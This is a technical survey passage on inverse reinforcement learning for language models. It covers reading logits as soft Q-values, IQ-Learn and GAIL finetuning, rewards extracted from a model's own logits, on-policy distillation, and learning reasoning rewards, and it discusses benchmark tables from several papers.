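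Language models learn by maximising the log-probability of each next token in existing text. This is the behavioural cloning objective, both in pretraining on vast amounts of text and in supervised finetuning, which continues the same training on a smaller set of good answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes both stages as cloning. It argues that an explicit reward is still useful, partly because it can be used to rank a model's answers after training. Language models also share the weakness of cloning, because in use they have to continue their own text.

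### What the logits determine

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, proved that these logits solve the offline IQ-Learn problem with no penalty on the reward. The proof is short because, without the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which next-token training already maximises. The logits can therefore serve as soft Q-values, and the inverse soft Bellman operator turns them into a reward for each token:

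r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').

Over a complete answer y to a prompt x, the values in between cancel:

Σ r(s,a) = α log π(y|x) + V(x).

An answer's total reward is thus α times its log-probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt.

However, the rewards of individual tokens are arbitrary. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a constant to all the logits in one state changes no probability, so the level of V can be badly wrong in a well-trained model. At the junction with α = 1, suppose the logits are 0 for "stop", log 2 for "go", and 0 for "left" and "right". Every token then has a reward of zero. If both logits at B rise by 5, the probabilities stay the same, but "go" now has a reward of −5, and "left" and "right" have 5 each. A similar argument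 in *LC-ERD* (2026) shows only that the two problems have the same set of solutions, which includes every such offset, so it does not prove the paper's conclusion that the logits are identical to the soft Q-function.

### IQ-Learn as a finetuning method

Wulfmeier and colleagues put the penalty back and used the result to finetune language models. Their loss for each demonstrated token is

−log π(a|s) + λ (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²,

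where V comes from the logits. The first term is ordinary finetuning, and the expression in brackets is the implied reward, so this is the offline IQ-Learn loss in a different notation. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary finetuning again.

The second term fixes the offsets by pulling implied rewards towards zero. If the model were a lookup table with one demonstrated answer per prompt, the term would do nothing else, because the table could give that answer a probability of 1 and every state along it a value of 0 without incurring a penalty. Any effect on what a real model writes must therefore come from a neural network sharing weights across contexts.

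The experiments used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were summarising news articles and online posts, solving school maths problems, and translating from English to German. On T5, the gains in task performance over ordinary finetuning were small, though clear on the maths problems. The gain in variety, measured by how little the model's answers overlapped in wording, was larger. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary finetuning was a poor substitute, because performance fell sharply as the weight of the bonus rose.

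The exact value of λ mattered little in the translation experiments. After ordinary finetuning, PaLM 2 scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. With λ between 0.05 and 1, it scored between 33.7 and 35.7, and the value that did best on the development data gave 34.6. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 on small parts of the news dataset, ordinary finetuning overfitted and IQ-Learn did not, which suggests that the penalty works mainly as a regulariser. An IQ-Learn update took 4% longer than an ordinary one on the smallest T5 model, and 31% to 44% longer on the two larger ones.

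GAIL was much harder to use. A language model can end the episode at any point by writing the end marker, so negative rewards can teach it to stop immediately. With positive rewards, it often wrote until it reached the length limit. Wulfmeier and colleagues could stabilise GAIL on T5 only by starting from a finetuned model, and GAIL remained very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2.

Training on the model's own output helped less than it does in robotics. Adding text generated by the model to IQ-Learn's training data made the model's answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model cannot take back a token. They built a small navigation problem in which 10% of moves go wrong. Training on the agent's own attempts raised the success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return from a wrong move, but made little difference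 when it could not.

They also tested whether the implied rewards correlate with text quality. With some practice data included, the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and its score was 0.64 for summarising posts, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. For ordinary finetuning, all three correlations were close to zero.

### Rewards from a model's own logits

That last result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who report that an existing model's logits contain a good reward without further training, but the two tests made different comparisons. Wulfmeier and colleagues correlated rewards with scores across a whole validation set, so the arbitrary term V(x) varied from one answer to the next. Li and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt, where V(x) should cancel.

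Their main test was RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward correctly identifies the better of two answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50. The second and third rows show results for models trained specifically to provide rewards. For the last row, they simply asked the model used for the first row whether each answer was good.

| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
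|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Asking the model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The extracted reward matches the best trained reward overall because it leads in chat. It does little better than guessing on maths and code. The logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, so the result does not show how good a reward from pretraining alone would be.

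The calculation also departs from the theory because Li and colleagues gave each successive token less weight, multiplying by 0.93 per token until the weight reached 0.03. The intermediate values cancel only in a plain sum, so the arbitrary offsets affect the weighted total. At the junction, with a weight of 0.93 on the second token, raising the logits at B by 5 gives "go left" a total of −0.35, compared with 0 for "stop". Lowering them by 5 gives "go left" +0.35, although the model behaves the same way in both cases.

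Li and colleagues prove two theorems about the plain sum. Both assume that a single soft-optimal expert wrote the training text, and that the model's log-probability for every token in every context is within ε of the expert's. Under the first theorem, the preferences implied by the extracted reward differ from those implied by the expert's true reward by at most αHε/2 for answers of H tokens. With α = 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, this bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.002.

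The second theorem concerns reinforcement learning on the extracted reward. The bound on the clone's shortfall in reward grows with H²ε, while the bound for the newly trained policy grows only with Hε. This difference depends on scoring policies by reward alone. If the score also includes entropy, as in the objective the expert is supposed to maximise, the clone's shortfall is α times its KL divergence from the expert, which is at most αHε without further training.

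The new training changes the temperature, as in CSIL. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy for this reward always gives the answer that the original model considered most probable. Li and colleagues note that a second round of training would therefore achieve nothing.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a hard competition, to 10.7 on Minerva. In this experiment the weights fell by 5% per token with no minimum, so the first 50 tokens of a long answer carried 92% of the weight. In the paper's example, the original model drifted into Python code and nonsense, so part of the gain may come from tidier answers. The trained model was compared only with the original model, so such effects cannot be separated from better reasoning.

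A reward based on a model's own confidence also favours text that is easy to predict, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls a triviality bias. To counter it, the paper compares a specialist model, finetuned on good examples from one field, with a generalist model, and adds a correction that depends on the token's probability. The comparison resembles CSIL's log ratio, with the generalist in place of the uniform prior.

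### Many authors with different aims

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind Li and colleagues' result. Pretraining text comes from a huge number of people with different goals and levels of skill. The model can still fit this text perfectly, since imitation does not require a soft-optimal expert, but the extracted reward need not describe what any of the writers wanted.

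One problem is that the reward measures how common a text is. If nine authors in ten answer a question with a misconception and one gives the right answer, the misconception's reward is higher by log 9 (about 2.2) at α = 1. Training on this reward without an entropy bonus would make the model repeat the misconception every time.

Disagreement among authors about values causes a different problem. Suppose two equally large groups of soft-optimal authors answer the same prompt, with α = 1. Within each group, the log-probability of an answer equals the group's reward for it plus a constant.

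| Answer | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 | Probability in the combined text | Average of the two log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | −2.48 |
| Y | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.290 | −1.24 |
| Z | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.355 | −2.48 |

Averaging the two groups' rewards would rank Y first, because both groups find it acceptable. The reward extracted from a model of the combined text ranks Y last, because a text scores well if one group writes it often, however much the other group avoids it.

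Context reduces the problem, since the prompt and the text so far indicate what kind of author is writing. Li and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for one of four fields before extracting the reward. The reward matched 76.9% of the preferences in an academic dataset with the instructions for academic work, but only 30.4% with the instructions for entertainment. A prompt can therefore select among the aims represented in the training text, but someone has to decide whose aims those should be. Finetuning on carefully chosen answers involves the same decision.

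### On-policy distillation

The problem of many authors is less severe when the expert is another language model, because its policy is known exactly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, calculates how probable each of the student's tokens would have been. The student's reward for a token is

log π_teacher(a|s) − log π_student(a|s).

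The first part is a reward equal to the teacher's log-policy, and the second is an entropy bonus with α = 1, so the student does best by matching the teacher.

If the soft-optimal agent at the junction teaches a student that initially chooses uniformly at random in both states, the student's first rewards are the same as CSIL's for that agent, because CSIL's prior is also uniform. CSIL keeps its prior fixed, but the student's probabilities change during training, so its reward shrinks to zero as they approach the teacher's. Scherer and colleagues note the same resemblance when discussing Zhong and colleagues (2026), who used on-policy distillation to improve large robot models.

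Finetuning the student on the teacher's text is ordinary cloning, which trains the student only in contexts that the teacher produces. On-policy distillation, like DAgger, corrects the student in contexts that the student reaches by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and at best it reproduces the teacher, including the teacher's errors. Li and colleagues propose a variant that trains the student on the teacher's extracted reward, but they do not test it. Without the entropy term, training on that reward would push the student towards the teacher's most probable answers instead of the teacher's full range of answers.

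### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train this ability with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths and coding. For tasks without such a check, experts may still have written plenty of good answers.

Finetuning makes poor use of these answers because they rarely include the expert's reasoning. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which has too many terms to compute. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) avoid the sum by learning a reward for answers alone. They train the reward with the maximum-entropy gradient, which raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the model's own.

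Their method, RARO, gets its reward from a critic, which is the same language model in a second role. The critic is given an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward when it picks correctly, and the model earns one when the critic picks the model's answer instead. A tie gives each of them part of the reward. An earlier version judged one answer at a time, but as the model improved, the critic could only guess and its rewards became noise. GAIL's discriminator has the same weakness.

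The table shows accuracy in per cent on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, and on DeepMath, a set of general maths problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | Finetuning | RARO | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
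| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from a checkable reward on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% of it on DeepMath. It beat finetuning throughout, partly because the finetuned models had learned to answer without reasoning. On Countdown, finetuning scored 40.7% at every token limit, while RARO rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. Although the RARO model could not delete what it had written, it had learned to try combinations, detect errors and start again.

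These tasks do not fully test learning without a checker. The critic is given the expert's answer, so on a maths problem it can do much of what a checker does by comparing the two answers. Poetry is closer to the intended use. GPT-5 rated the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem above the expert's in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after finetuning. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5 was the only judge.

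When the demonstrations do include reasoning, a learner can try to reward the individual steps. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier on chains of reasoning and use its log-odds as the reward, as AIRL does. A classifier trained only to separate the expert's text from the model's could succeed by recognising the expert's style. They therefore count the model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and add deliberately corrupted expert reasoning to the bad examples. Agreement with a known answer thus again partly substitutes for a checker.

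The next table shows accuracy in per cent on school maths (GSM8K), university-level questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The reward applies either to the whole chain, judged at its last token, or to each token separately.

| Task | Model | Finetuning | Reward at the last token | Reward at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 |
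| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.5 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

When the reward came at the last token, the method beat finetuning in seven of nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K were large. Rewarding every token was less stable, and in one case it cut accuracy to little more than half that of finetuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

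The learned reward also helped select answers after training. Choosing the highest-rewarded of 16 answers beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, but it was for the weakest GSM8K model, which rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below the accuracy from finetuning.

Rewards for individual tokens were more useful for finding errors than for training models. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single wrong number or operation into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best classifier, this drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The classifier was trained on corrupted reasoning, so a model's own errors may be harder to find.
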